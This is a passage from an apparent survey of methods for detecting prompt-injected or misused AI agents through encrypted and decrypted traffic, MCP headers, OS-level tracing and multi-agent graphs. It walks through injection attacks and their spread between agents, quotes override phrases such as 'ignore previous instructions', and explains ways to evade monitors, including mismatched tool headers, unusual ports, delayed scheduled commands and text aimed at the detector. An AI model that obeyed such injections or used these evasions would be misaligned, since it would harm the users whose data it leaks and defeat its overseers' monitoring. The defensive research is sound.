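| YaTC, NetMamba (each) | 5 | 0 | 92.8% |
| TFusion, TrafficFormer (each) | 6 | 0 | 93.3% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 17 | 2 | 97.6% |

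AWF caught three malicious runs and raised three false alarms, so it was only as accurate as a detector that never flags anything. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.

YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the website attacks, but no malicious code generation and no attempts to escape the restricted environment. Each caught only five or six runs in total, so there were only about half a dozen website attacks. An agent that attacks a website scans it and sends it many test requests, which produces distinctive traffic. An agent that writes malicious code mostly exchanges text with the model provider, as it does when it writes any other code, and the harmful part is in the encrypted text.

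Some methods did find a signal in all three kinds of misuse. Tik-Tok, which uses the direction and timing of packets, made only four errors in the 209 runs. Li and colleagues suggest that malicious coding runs differ from ordinary ones in that the agent repeatedly tries to get around restrictions, makes extra model calls and changes strategy.

Even the better methods would produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. With 10 malicious runs in 10,000, Deep Fingerprinting's precision would be about 7%. The methods that raised no false alarms in testing might do no better, because a detector with an actual false positive rate of 1.6% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 189 harmless runs.

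### Recognising the recording

The 3,114 runs in ANT cover only 659 problems, an average of almost five runs per problem. Li and colleagues split the runs at random, so the training and test sets could contain different attempts at the same problem.

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, measured how much the split between training and test data can affect a classifier's score. They trained a classifier to recognise types of app, such as games or video calls, from encrypted 5G traffic. With a random split, its average F1 was 0.992. When they kept all the traffic from each recording on one side of the split, the score fell to 0.567. Each recording contained a single app, so with a random split the classifier could succeed by recognising the recording.

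On a second data set, keeping recordings together made no difference, but the score fell from 0.78 to 0.59 when the test used only servers absent from the training data. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend checking, before training, how well a single identifier such as the server's address predicts the answer.

ANT avoids the simplest shortcuts by hiding addresses and keeping each run whole. A stricter test would also keep all attempts at the same problem together. Pouryousef and colleagues did this for their team tasks, so repeated attempts could not inflate those scores.

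### From malicious tasks to injections

ANT shows that some network activity, such as attacking a website, is recognisable even when the traffic is encrypted. However, it contains no prompt injections, so it does not measure how well any method detects them. In its malicious runs, the user gave the agent a harmful task, and the agent worked on it throughout. In a partial hijack, only one or two steps serve the attacker, and their traffic is mixed with traffic from the user's task.

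No published study appears to measure prompt injection detection from encrypted traffic alone. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) names an agent hijacked by prompt injection as the main threat, but its experiments use synthetic traffic and include no injected agent. *ShieldNet* (2026), which tests malicious tools, relies on decryption to recover details such as the path and status of each web request.

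The closest test without access to content uses radio receivers instead of network sensors. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the faint electromagnetic signals from a computer's processor and memory, with the aim of checking an agent even after an attacker has taken over the operating system. The data covered 16 harmless operations, such as analysing a database, and 22 malicious ones. In the main test, ClawGuard detected every attack, with a false positive rate of 1.16%.

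That result is probably too favourable. Gan and colleagues later found that one of their two original radio frequencies partly reflected how the computer adjusted its processor speed. With a better-chosen pair of frequencies, ClawGuard caught 90.3% of attacks in a smaller set of attack types. The tests also used ready-made malicious operations, so they do not cover the earlier stage, when an agent reads an injection and decides whether to follow it.

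### The privacy cost

Anyone on the network path can use the same analysis to learn about an agent's user. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer a question by visiting 70 to 140 web domains. They used the domains and the timing of the visits to infer the user's prompt. By their own measure, the reconstructed prompts captured more than 73% of the purpose and subject matter of the originals. Over several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits of simulated users.

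Running an agent on a personal computer doesn't prevent this, because the agent still has to contact the websites. The attack still worked when Jeong and colleagues hid 40% of the visits. Decoy prompts and limits on which sites the agent visited made the attack 29% less effective on average.

AgentPrint can also predict a person's occupational group from the agents they use. For simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, its top three predictions out of 12 groups included the correct one 73.9% of the time. The figure was 58.9% across all occupations, and 69.1% in a study of 49 real people, based on the agents they preferred to use.

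An outsider may also be able to act on what encrypted traffic shows. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) describes an observer who knows only which agents are in contact, when, and how much data they exchange. In three simulated scenarios, the observer recognised the start of a workflow and completed a competing action before the agents finished.

A company that analyses its own agents' traffic can learn the same things about its staff. If an employee asks a research agent about symptoms of depression, the clinic websites and support forums the agent visits may reveal the subject without any decryption. This kind of monitoring can therefore intrude on employees' privacy even if it never reads the content of messages, so the company needs to limit who can search the records and how long it keeps them.

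According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), several AI providers now disguise their traffic by padding packets or sending words in batches, which defeats an earlier method of reconstructing text from packet sizes. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that the topic of a conversation can be inferred from packet sizes and timing, and found that batching, extra packets and random padding each reduced this risk without eliminating it. These measures also make traffic less useful to a company looking for hijacked agents, since its sensors receive the same disguised packets as an eavesdropper.

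## Detection from decrypted traffic and protocol records

If a company can decrypt its agents' traffic, it can read their requests instead of guessing from packet sizes what they are doing. In TLS inspection, a proxy that the company controls decrypts each request and encrypts it again before passing it on. The proxy can record the full web address, the content and, for agents that use MCP, the name of the tool being called.

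### How TLS inspection works

Normally, an agent's software connects directly to a website and checks its certificate, a signed file that proves the site's identity. With inspection, the agent connects to the proxy, and the proxy opens a second connection to the site. The proxy presents its own certificate to the agent, so the company first installs a file on each machine that makes software trust that certificate. Cloudflare's *TLS decryption* describes this set-up for Gateway, a service that filters companies' internet traffic.

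The table shows what inspection would add to the record of the upload in the supplier example (the path is invented).

| Detail | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Host | docs-review.example | docs-review.example |
| Method | Hidden | POST, which sends data |
| Path | Hidden | /upload/contracts |
| Body | About 2,390 KB | The text of 14 contracts |
| Status | Hidden | 200, which means success |

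In EchoLeak, inspection would also have recorded the full web address containing the stolen text, but only if the company inspected traffic to Microsoft's own domains.

Some companies used to decrypt recorded traffic with a copy of their server's private key, which required no proxy. Version 1.3 of the TLS encryption protocol, the current version, protects past traffic even if someone obtains that key. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) demonstrate other ways for a company to monitor its internal TLS 1.3 traffic, both live and afterwards.

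A proxy can't decrypt every connection. Some software accepts only a particular certificate for a service, a practice called pinning, and rejects the proxy's. Some services require a certificate from the client, which the proxy can't pass on. Companies often exempt these connections from inspection, and Gateway then doesn't log the web requests in them. By default, Gateway also inspects only the two standard ports for web traffic, so a hijacked agent could avoid inspection by using another port.

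### Tool names in MCP requests

An MCP request over the web carries the tool's name in its body, which ordinary network equipment doesn't read. Since a July 2026 revision of the protocol, the name also appears in a header, one of the short labelled lines at the start of a web request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, this is meant to let gateways and monitoring tools inspect requests without reading the body.

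| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| MCP-Protocol-Version header | 2026-07-28 |
| Mcp-Method header | tools/call |
| Mcp-Name header | read_file |
| Authorization header | The agent's access token |
| Body | The method and tool name again, and the file to read |

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, notes that limiting calls to one tool now requires only a counter based on headers. A gateway could use the same headers to build baselines or score transitions between tools.

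The revision also removed the identifier that a server could give each session in earlier versions. Without it, a gateway has to group calls by user, device and time, and may mix up two agents that the same employee runs at once.

An attacker might put a harmless tool name in the header and a different one in the body. MCP requires servers that read the body to reject requests in which the names differ, but a malicious server can ignore this rule. A gateway that has decrypted the body should therefore compare the names itself. Older versions of MCP did not require this check, and the protocol advises gateways that enforce rules based on these headers to reject requests from those versions.

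### Cloudflare's test for MCP traffic

An employee can connect an agent to a new MCP server with one line of configuration, and the server's address may look like any other. In a tutorial on its older method, Cloudflare searches logs for "mcp" in host names and for paths such as /mcp and /sse, which misses servers whose addresses contain none of these. Scanning request bodies for MCP's method names can find some of those servers, but the scan covers only the first 1,024 bytes, so it could miss a request with long inputs before the method name.

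In August 2026, Cloudflare added a test for the MCP-Protocol-Version header. Gerstenhaber and Johnson explain in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that Gateway marks any decrypted request with this header as MCP. Gateway's logs also show whether the request came through the company's MCP portal, a managed entry point to approved servers, or directly from an employee's device. Administrators can see which servers and users are involved, and can block MCP requests that did not come through the portal.

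A direct request may go to a server the company has not approved. Even if the server is approved, the request bypasses the portal's access rules and its log of tool use.

The header is strong evidence that a request uses MCP, but many MCP requests lack it because older clients leave it out of their first request and the oldest never send it. Gateway also misses any traffic that the company doesn't route through it or has exempted from inspection, as well as calls to MCP servers on the employee's own machine, since those calls never cross the network.

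The test does not check whether a call serves the user's task. Suppose the company in the supplier example keeps its mail, supplier database and file store behind the portal. The hijacked assistant reads the 14 contracts by the approved path, so the rule allows the reads. The upload to docs-review.example is an ordinary web request with no MCP header, so the rule does not apply to it and the attack succeeds.

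When Gerstenhaber and Johnson wrote, Gateway could not yet apply rules to individual tools. Cloudflare's own MCP servers apply such rules with software called WriteGuard, which gives each tool a risk level and can block a critical action before it runs.

### Searching MCP messages for known phrases

Splunk's *MCP Prompt Injection*, a rule for the company's log-search software, searches incoming MCP messages for seven phrases used in injections, including "ignore previous instructions", "system prompt override" and "new directive". A match can reveal an injection even if the agent refused it, and gives an investigator the suspicious text and the machine involved.

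An attacker can evade phrase matching by writing the injected instructions as if to a person, as in EchoLeak. Splunk warns that security writing that quotes injection phrases can cause false alarms, and "new directive" could also match a memo from management.

Splunk gives no detection or false positive rates for the rule and leaves it off by default. Once a company turns it on, the search runs every hour and leaves out the latest ten minutes. An alert can therefore arrive 10 to 70 minutes after the message, while the hijacked assistant finished in about one minute.

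### ShieldNet: from packets to a list of events

*ShieldNet*, published in April 2026, applies a language model to decrypted traffic. It looks for tools with malicious code, not for prompt injections. In one of its examples, a user asks for the time in Kolkata, and the agent calls a time tool, which returns the correct time. Meanwhile, code that the researchers added to the tool copies the configuration of another device on the network. Neither the tool's description nor its answer reveals the copying.

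The system works in five steps:

1. A proxy on the agent's machine decrypts web traffic, while a separate program records every packet. The researchers block QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic that would bypass the proxy.
2. ShieldNet turns the packets into a timed list of events, such as a DNS lookup or the start of an encrypted connection. Each event includes the two endpoints and details such as packet size.
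3. It inserts the decrypted web requests and responses into the list by time. These include the method, host, path and status.
4. It writes each event as one line of text.
5. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the list and labels it either harmless or as one of the types of attack. The researchers trained it for this on about 6,000 examples.

The table summarises the list for the time tool.

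| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| Request to the model provider | The user's question and the names of two tools |
| Reply | A call to the time tool |
| Dozens of requests to another device | Queries in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment |
| Ping and reply | A short test message between the same two devices |
| Request to the model provider | The tool's answer, with the time in Kolkata |
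| Reply | The agent's answer to the user |

ShieldNet labelled this case correctly. GPT-4.1 called it harmless, and its explanation mentioned only the user's question and the tool's normal use.

For live use, ShieldNet checks the latest 100 events each time 50 new ones arrive, and raises an alert if any check finds an attack. The short window keeps each check quick, but if an agent reads a private file and uploads it more than 100 events later, no check covers both actions. A brief attack may also be over before the next check. The researchers demonstrated live detection with Claude Code but published no error rates for it.

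### ShieldNet's results

The researchers built a benchmark from 109 real MCP servers with 984 tools. They had a coding agent add malicious code to the tools for 29 kinds of network attack, such as scanning for other machines or uploading data to cloud storage. The table gives results for individual recordings, each of one tool call.

| Detector | False positive rate | F1 | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
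| GPT-4.1, from tool inputs and outputs | 1.1% | 0.023 | 11% |
| Suricata, a standard network detector | 0% | 0.062 | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B without the extra training | 84.7% | 0.774 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1, from network events | 17.3% | 0.854 | 40% |
| Safe-NID, a neural network detector | 100% | 0.974 | 40% |
| ShieldNet | 0.8% | 0.995 | 21% |

The researchers also scored whole tools, flagging a tool if any of its recordings looked malicious. ShieldNet wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tools. Without decryption, the figure rose to 89.6%, because the model often mistook ordinary encrypted traffic for data theft. If the researchers did not retrain the model on lists without decrypted events, that may explain part of the rise.

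The version without decryption flagged almost every harmless tool but still had an F1 of 0.977, because most cases in the benchmark are malicious. Safe-NID flags everything, so its recall is 1 and its precision equals p, the share of cases that are malicious. Its F1 of 0.974 therefore equals 2p ÷ (1 + p), which gives p = 0.974 ÷ 1.026, or about 95%. The size of the benchmark fits this estimate. Its 19,961 combinations of server, tool and attack come to about 20 versions of each tool, probably one harmless and the rest malicious.

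The false positive rate is therefore more useful here than F1. ShieldNet's rate of 0.8% is low, but if one recording in 1,000 were malicious, only about 11% of its alerts would be correct.

### A marker in every attack

A more serious doubt is whether the model learned to detect the attacks or a marker that the researchers added to them. To confirm that each attack had run, they made every malicious script also send a marker, such as a ping, and kept only the attack recordings that contained it. Harmless recordings had no such marker, so the model could have learned to rely on it if the markers stayed in the data.

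*ShieldNet* describes filtering out software updates and the proxy's own traffic but does not mention removing the markers. The printed list for the time tool still contains a ping and its reply, right after the SNMP queries. The queries and the ping come from a different network address than the agent's ordinary requests, which could be another giveaway.

ShieldNet did well on three kinds of attack that it had not trained on, with F1 scores of 0.949 to 0.982. But those attack scripts also sent markers, so these scores don't show how much ShieldNet relies on them. GPT-4.1, which had no training examples from which to learn the markers, did much worse on the same events. ShieldNet may have learned to use the markers as a shortcut, but the gap could also reflect the ordinary benefit of training. Retraining and retesting ShieldNet on recordings with all markers removed would show how much they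 matter.

### Could the method detect prompt injections?

In the benchmark, the model chooses the right tool for the user's request, and the tool's own code does the harm. The benchmark contains no prompt injections, in which the tools usually work as intended but the model calls them for the attacker.

The method could still apply when an injection causes network activity, because ShieldNet examines traffic regardless of what produced it. If injected text makes a coding agent run a command that scans the company's network, the events may be the same as if a malicious tool had run the scan. The decrypted traffic also includes the agent's exchange with the model provider, so the list of events could include the user's request, the injected text and the action that followed, which is most of what an investigator needs.

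However, the injected text then also reaches the detector. An attacker could add a line intended to make the detector's model label the traffic harmless. ShieldNet's model can only return a label, which limits the damage, but a false "harmless" label would still let the attack go undetected.

Inspecting decrypted traffic misses some injections. ShieldNet does not cover actions on the agent's own machine, such as deleting a file or changing its permissions. The proxy also can't read the content of connections that use certificate pinning. Misuse of an approved service is harder still to detect, because every request looks valid even after decryption. When an agent copies private code into a public change on GitHub, the host, method and status are the same as for ordinary work. A detector would have to compare the content with what the user asked for, and ShieldNet's benchmark doesn't test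 that.

### Reading the text on the agent's machine

A company that controls the agent's machine can read the traffic there instead of at a proxy. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the operating system. The tool copies text from the encryption library just before encryption or just after decryption. No proxy has to replace a certificate, so certificate pinning doesn't block it. The tool also records the files the agent opens, the commands it runs and the connections it makes.

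AgentSight links an action to the model's reply by checking whether the agent's software started the process that performed the action, whether the action came within half a second of the reply, and whether the action and the reply contain the same file name, address or command. A second language model then looks for actions that don't fit the agent's goal.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a real indirect injection. A coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with hidden text. The agent obeyed the text and sent a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. This test is closer to the problem than ShieldNet's benchmark, but it covers one case and gives no detection or false positive rate. Monitoring made tasks take 2.9% longer on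 average.

An attacker can also delay the harmful step. A hijacked agent might schedule a command that another program will start an hour later, when the agent is no longer running. AgentSight would lose the connection between the command and the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps it by labelling each file the agent writes with the model exchange that led to it. The label passes to any program that later opens the file. In a test, the labels linked a scheduled command to the exchange in which the agent had created it. The added time was 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often the labels miss a link or create a false one.

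### The cost of keeping decrypted content

Tool inputs can contain customer data or source code, and the Authorization header contains a working credential, so a log of whole requests is a valuable target for attackers. The proxy is also a target because it handles everyone's traffic in readable form. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, urges administrators to review the National Security Agency's guidance on the risks of inspection. Cloudflare says Gateway decrypts and inspects requests only in memory, although it may store some web content in an encrypted cache.

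Agents make the storage problem worse because they resend the same content in successive requests. In the normal run of the supplier example, the e-mail appears once in the mail service's reply and again in each of the next three requests to the model provider. A complete recording would hold four copies, and the company would have to find them all if the supplier asked for its data to be deleted.

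Removing credentials before storage has very little effect on detection, but removing the rest of the text does more harm because investigators and detectors such as DriftNet rely on it. A company could keep tool names, destinations and sizes for months but delete the full text after a few days unless a task raised an alert. If it discovered a delayed attack weeks later, it would still have the list of calls, but probably not the message that started them.

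## Detecting injection that passes from agent to agent

Many companies split work among several agents, each with its own tools. Suppose the company in the supplier example replaces its assistant with four agents. A planner takes the employee's request and assigns tasks, a mail agent reads e-mail, a file agent searches the shared files, and a web agent sends requests to outside sites. If a supplier's e-mail contains a hidden instruction to upload the contracts, the mail agent can't carry it out because it has no upload tool. But it can pass the instruction on, and the web agent may then upload the contracts without having read the e-mail. To find the cause, a monitor has to trace the instruction across the agents.

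### How an injection reaches another agent

The planner is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents. The table shows four routes by which an injection could move through the team.

| Route | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The mail agent repeats the hidden instruction in its summary | Log of messages between agents |
| Shared file or memory | The mail agent saves the instruction in the team's notes, and the file agent loads the notes the next day | Log of file and memory access |
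| Tool result | The file agent forwards a search result that contains the instruction | Tool results in the agent log |
| Orchestrator | The planner turns the instruction into a task for the web agent | Log of assigned tasks |

The theft from Grok's wallet used the message route, because Bankrbot obeyed a public reply. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an attack that combines two others. A tool result tells a compliance agent to approve every request. The agent then sends an approval to the orchestrator, which trusts the agent and passes the approval on. Scanning the orchestrator's message for injected phrases would find nothing, because the message contains only an approval.

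Injection through shared files is harder to trace because the two agents may never exchange a message. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe a pattern in which an agent saves text from an attacker, the software later loads that text into a model's input, and the model then does something risky. Days may pass between the saving and the loading. Zha and Wang found 31 files and other stores that could carry text this way in three open-source agent systems, and they passed an injection across three hops between different systems. To detect this pattern, a monitor needs to record which agent last wrote to each shared file and whether it had read outside content beforehand.

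### How far injections have spread in tests

Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) describes an attack in which injected instructions make one agent copy them to the next. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) classifies it as an attack that spreads through communication between agents.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread in the chat-controlled agent OpenClaw. They counted an attack as successful only if the target agent saved the instruction in its settings, acted on it after a restart and passed it on in a later conversation. Of 2,250 attempts with five language models, 63% succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

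They also measured how far an injection travelled without further help from the attacker, stopping each chain after five hops. These tests used Minimax-M2.5, so the last two columns of the table show a bad case.

| What the infected agent sent | Success, five models | Success per hop | Average chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| A recommendation for a malicious add-on | 82% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
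| The instruction itself | 55% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

Chains that relied on the instruction itself were shorter because each agent reworded it. An order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague, so searching for exact copies would miss some of these messages. The link and the add-on's name stay the same, so a company that finds one infected agent can search its records for others that received them.

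Across the five models, the attack's average success rate rose from 46% after the first attempt to 63% after up to three. Some agents also spread the instruction without acting on it. With Kimi-K2.5, 65% of targets saved the instruction and 55% passed it on, but only 48% carried out the harmful action. A monitor that checked only for harmful commands would miss some of the agents spreading the instruction.

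Zhang and colleagues also estimate how fast an outbreak could grow. If each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and 84% of those attacks succeed, it infects an average of 4.2 agents per cycle. They calculated this figure and did not measure it in an actual outbreak. Their experiments ran separate copies of OpenClaw on one machine, with a relay in place of real chat services. The estimate also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts.

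### What spread looks like in traffic

A company can look for spread in the pattern of messages even if it doesn't recognise the injected text.

| Sign | What to count | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Similar messages fanning out | Agents that receive close copies of one message | A planner gives several agents the same task |
| New contacts | Pairs of agents that have never exchanged messages | A new agent joins the team |
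| Attempts after a refusal | Repeated requests to an agent that has declined | The first request was unclear |
| Split collection and sending | Private reads by one agent, then an upload by another | The user asked for a report to go to an auditor |

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds sudden bursts of activity, unusual patterns of agents joining and leaving, and repeated probing for personal information.

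Fan-out alone is weak evidence, because orchestrators send similar messages to many agents all day. The recipients' next actions are more useful evidence. After an ordinary announcement, they reply to the sender or start work, but in an outbreak some of them send a similar message to other agents. A monitor could therefore count how often an agent receives a message and soon afterwards sends a close copy to a new recipient. Comparing the messages' embeddings would catch many reworded copies.

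New contacts and bursts are visible in a record of which agent contacted which, and when. If the agents run on separate machines, network flows can supply this record even when the traffic is encrypted. If all four agents run inside one program, their messages never cross the network, so only the agent software can log them.

### A bad path made of normal messages

In the next example, the supplier's hidden instruction passes through all four agents. The employee has asked only for a summary of the e-mail and a draft reply.

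| Step | From | To | Content | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Mail agent | A request to summarise the supplier's e-mail | The employee asked for this |
| 2 | Mail agent | Planner | A summary, with a request for the contracts and the address docs-review.example | Suppliers often ask for documents |
| 3 | Planner | File agent | A request to put the current contracts in one folder | The file agent collects documents every day |
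| 4 | File agent | Planner | The location of the folder | It answers the planner's request |
| 5 | Planner | Web agent | A request to upload the folder to docs-review.example | The web agent often uploads files |

A record of who contacted whom would also look normal, since the planner works with the other three agents all day. The attack becomes visible when the monitor labels each piece of information with its origin and keeps the label as the information moves. The address in step 2 comes from outside content, and the folder in step 4 contains private files. In step 5, the planner asks the web agent to send those private files to that outside address.

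Such a path does not prove an attack, since the employee might have asked the team to send the supplier its contracts. The monitor has to compare the path with the original request, which here did not mention sending any files.

*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a defence that traces the path from the source of the data to the outgoing action, using the user's prompt, the planner's output, messages between agents and records of tool calls. It then applies fixed rules to that path. The main difficulty is accurately labelling which information each message came from, because a planner may reword a message or refer to "the folder" without naming it.

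### Scoring agents in a graph

Other detectors learn what a normal team conversation looks like. They represent the team as a graph in which each agent is a node and each message is an edge from the sender to the recipient. In most tests, the agents work in rounds, with each agent reading the messages it has received and writing a response.

The detector then calculates scores in three steps:

1. It turns each agent's response into an embedding and attaches this to the agent's node. Some detectors also attach an embedding of each message to its edge.
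2. A graph neural network, a model that processes linked data, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that sent it messages.
3. The detector uses the result to calculate a risk score for each agent, and repeats the process in the next round.

One way to calculate the score is to measure how far each agent is from the group's average. The table shows this with one invented number per agent instead of a full embedding.

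| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D | Average | Distances from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 3 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

In round 1, agent D stands out. By round 2, D has persuaded C, and all four agents are equally far from the average. The method works only while most agents are unaffected. Recording changes between rounds helps, because C's number has jumped by 4 while the others have stayed the same.

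### How the graph detectors compare

*G-Safeguard* (2025) introduced an early detector of this type. Later detectors include XG-Guard, described in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ACL language-technology conference in July 2026. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) try to trace how an attack spreads. *SentinelAgent* (2025) instead uses a language model to compare the graph with written security policies, and people review the results to reduce false alerts.

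| Detector | Information it uses | What it needs for training |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelAgent | Behaviour of agents and tools, in a graph built as they run | Written policies for the language model |
| G-Safeguard | Text of agents' responses and their connections | Conversations with labelled attackers |
| XG-Guard | The same, plus the separate words in each response | Conversations without attacks |
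| INFA-Guard | Text of responses and messages in each round, and connections | Labels for attackers and the agents they infect |
| PropGuard | Responses, messages, memory, tool results and connections | Simulated attacks with known paths |

All four trained detectors read the conversation text and use the record of who contacted whom as additional information. They therefore can't work from encrypted traffic, even though its size and timing can reveal what kind of task a team is working on.

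XG-Guard is the easiest of the four to train for a new team, because it doesn't need labelled attacks. Its AUROC ranged from 0.87 to nearly 1 across six sets of attacks and four team layouts. G-Safeguard, which was trained on labelled attacks, scored 0.95 to 1. BlindGuard, an earlier detector that also needs no labels, scored 0.56 to 0.94. XG-Guard can also highlight the words that raised an agent's score, though it sometimes highlights punctuation.

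However, Pan and colleagues had each detector flag the three agents with the highest scores. In a conversation without an attacker, that rule would always flag three harmless agents. A company would need a score threshold that allows the detector to flag no agents, and would then have to measure the detector's false positive rate.

INFA-Guard gives separate scores to the original attackers and the agents they have infected. Zhou and colleagues found that when they stopped only the original attackers, the infected agents could still spread the attack. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than when the team dealt with both groups. INFA-Guard also checks its results against the connections between agents. An infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour, so a suspected case with no suspicious neighbours may be a false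 alarm, or the detector may have missed a compromised neighbour.

Yan and colleagues tested three of the detectors and their repair methods on the same attacks. The table shows the attack success rate for teams of agents arranged in a chain. This rate is roughly the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
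| Misleading prompts (common-sense questions) | 52.0% | 26.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |
| Malicious tool content | 44.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| False records in memory | 29.3% | 11.3% | 10.3% | 6.7% |

PropGuard starts from the most suspicious responses and follows connections backwards and forwards through the rounds. It then corrects the source and reruns the later steps that depended on it. This repair probably explains part of its lead, since the figures measure repair as well as detection.

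The same problem affects INFA-Guard's own results. In that study, the attack success rate for malicious tool content fell from 67.5% to 2.1%, far below the 20.0% in Yan and colleagues' test. The two tests arranged their agents differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. INFA-Guard also has GPT-4o rewrite infected agents' responses and instructs it to give the correct answer. When the agents ran on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, some of the improvement on question-answering tasks may have come from GPT-4o's greater ability to answer the questions.

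A shared benchmark could measure detection separately from repair. According to *CatchBench* (2026), the GAMMAF benchmark inserts hostile agents into simulated debates and measures detection and attack success. One of its measures also counts wrong answers that no attacker caused, so its scores need careful interpretation too.

### Joining messages to operating-system events

A conversation log may leave out the harmful action. If one agent edits a script and another runs it, the messages show only that both tasks are finished, while the script may be sending out a password. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that standard health checks can also remain normal even when an attacker fully controls an agent.

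Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, present a system called MAScope that joins agents' messages to operating-system events. Their example also has four agents:

1. A planning agent divides the user's request into tasks.
2. A web agent downloads a configuration document from an outside site.
3. A code agent reads the document and updates a local script. The document causes it to add harmful code.
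4. An executor agent runs the script, which reads a private login key and sends it to an outside server.

Downloading a document, editing a script and running it are part of the assigned work. The theft appears in the operating system's records, which log that the key was read and that an outside connection was made. MAScope matches these events to the agents' messages by time and by shared details such as file paths and process numbers. It can then trace the outside connection back through the script to the downloaded document.

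Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, describe a later version under the name AScope. To decide which paths to examine, it gives each event a score:

event score = sensitivity of the data × weight of the operation × (1 + β if the destination is untrusted)

β is the extra weight for an untrusted destination. The score for a path is the sum of its event scores, each multiplied by γ raised to the power of the event's age. If γ were 0.9 and AScope measured age in minutes, an event with a score of 10 would contribute only about 0.02 after an hour, so an attacker could benefit from waiting. Setting γ to 1 would remove this weakness, but old and unrelated events would then count in full.

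A language model examines the highest-scoring paths. It checks whether the actions fit the user's request, whether sensitive data reached an untrusted destination, and whether control passed to something with more privileges than it should have.

Cai and colleagues tested AScope on ten multi-agent attack scenarios with about 2,000 log entries each. People had marked 72 malicious nodes, such as agents, files and processes. AScope found 55 of them and wrongly flagged two others, for an F1 of 85.3%. It correctly recovered 13 of 23 whole attack paths and reported three false ones, for a lower F1 of 66.7%. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported the same two F1 scores for the first full version in March, in *Beyond Input Guardrails*.

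When the same language model received the raw logs without the graph, its F1 for nodes was 21.9%, so joining the records helped. G-Safeguard scored 9.5%, but the comparison is unfair because G-Safeguard looks for bad agents in conversations, and many of the marked nodes were probably files or processes. All ten scenarios contained attacks, so the test doesn't show how often AScope would raise false alerts during normal work.

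A second test, on 645 runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, gives some idea of how AScope performs without operating-system records. It caught 284 of 288 successful attacks but flagged 22.7% of the other runs. AlignmentCheck, which checks actions against the user's goal, caught the same number of attacks and flagged 9.8% of the other runs. In those other runs, the attack did not reach its goal, so some of the alerts may reflect real injections that the agent resisted. The alert rate for ordinary runs could be lower.

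AScope took about one to three minutes to analyse each scenario, depending on the language model. The hijacked supplier assistant finished in about one minute, so AScope is better suited to investigating an attack than to stopping one that fast. *SAIGuard* (2026) aims to act earlier. Before agents act on a message, it simulates how the message might spread through the team and compares the result with patterns from normal conversations.

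### The six-agent study

Paul and Nandy presented their study at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. Their system had an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tested 14 attack routes:

- three through direct user input
- four through tool results
- four through messages between agents
- three through manipulation of the orchestrator, which they call cascading injection

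Injections in tool results succeeded in 43% of attempts. Four of the six agents could be made to exceed their assigned role in at least one way, even with protective instructions in their prompts.

Paul and Nandy then added four defences. Signing each message and recording its origin reduced successful injection between agents by 91%. Cleaning inputs and outputs passed between agents reduced indirect injection by 78%, and giving each agent only the tools for its role stopped every attempt to gain extra privileges. The fourth defence learned normal message patterns and flagged unusual messages before they reached the orchestrator, catching 84% of cascading attempts. Together, the defences reduced the overall success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%.

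The 84% is the figure most relevant to a traffic monitor, but it is hard to interpret because Paul and Nandy's presentation gives neither a false positive rate nor the number of attempts. The signatures can prove that the compliance agent sent an approval, but a compromised compliance agent can still sign a bad one. The recorded origin is more useful in that case, provided that it leads back to the tool result.

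### How closely test teams resemble deployed ones

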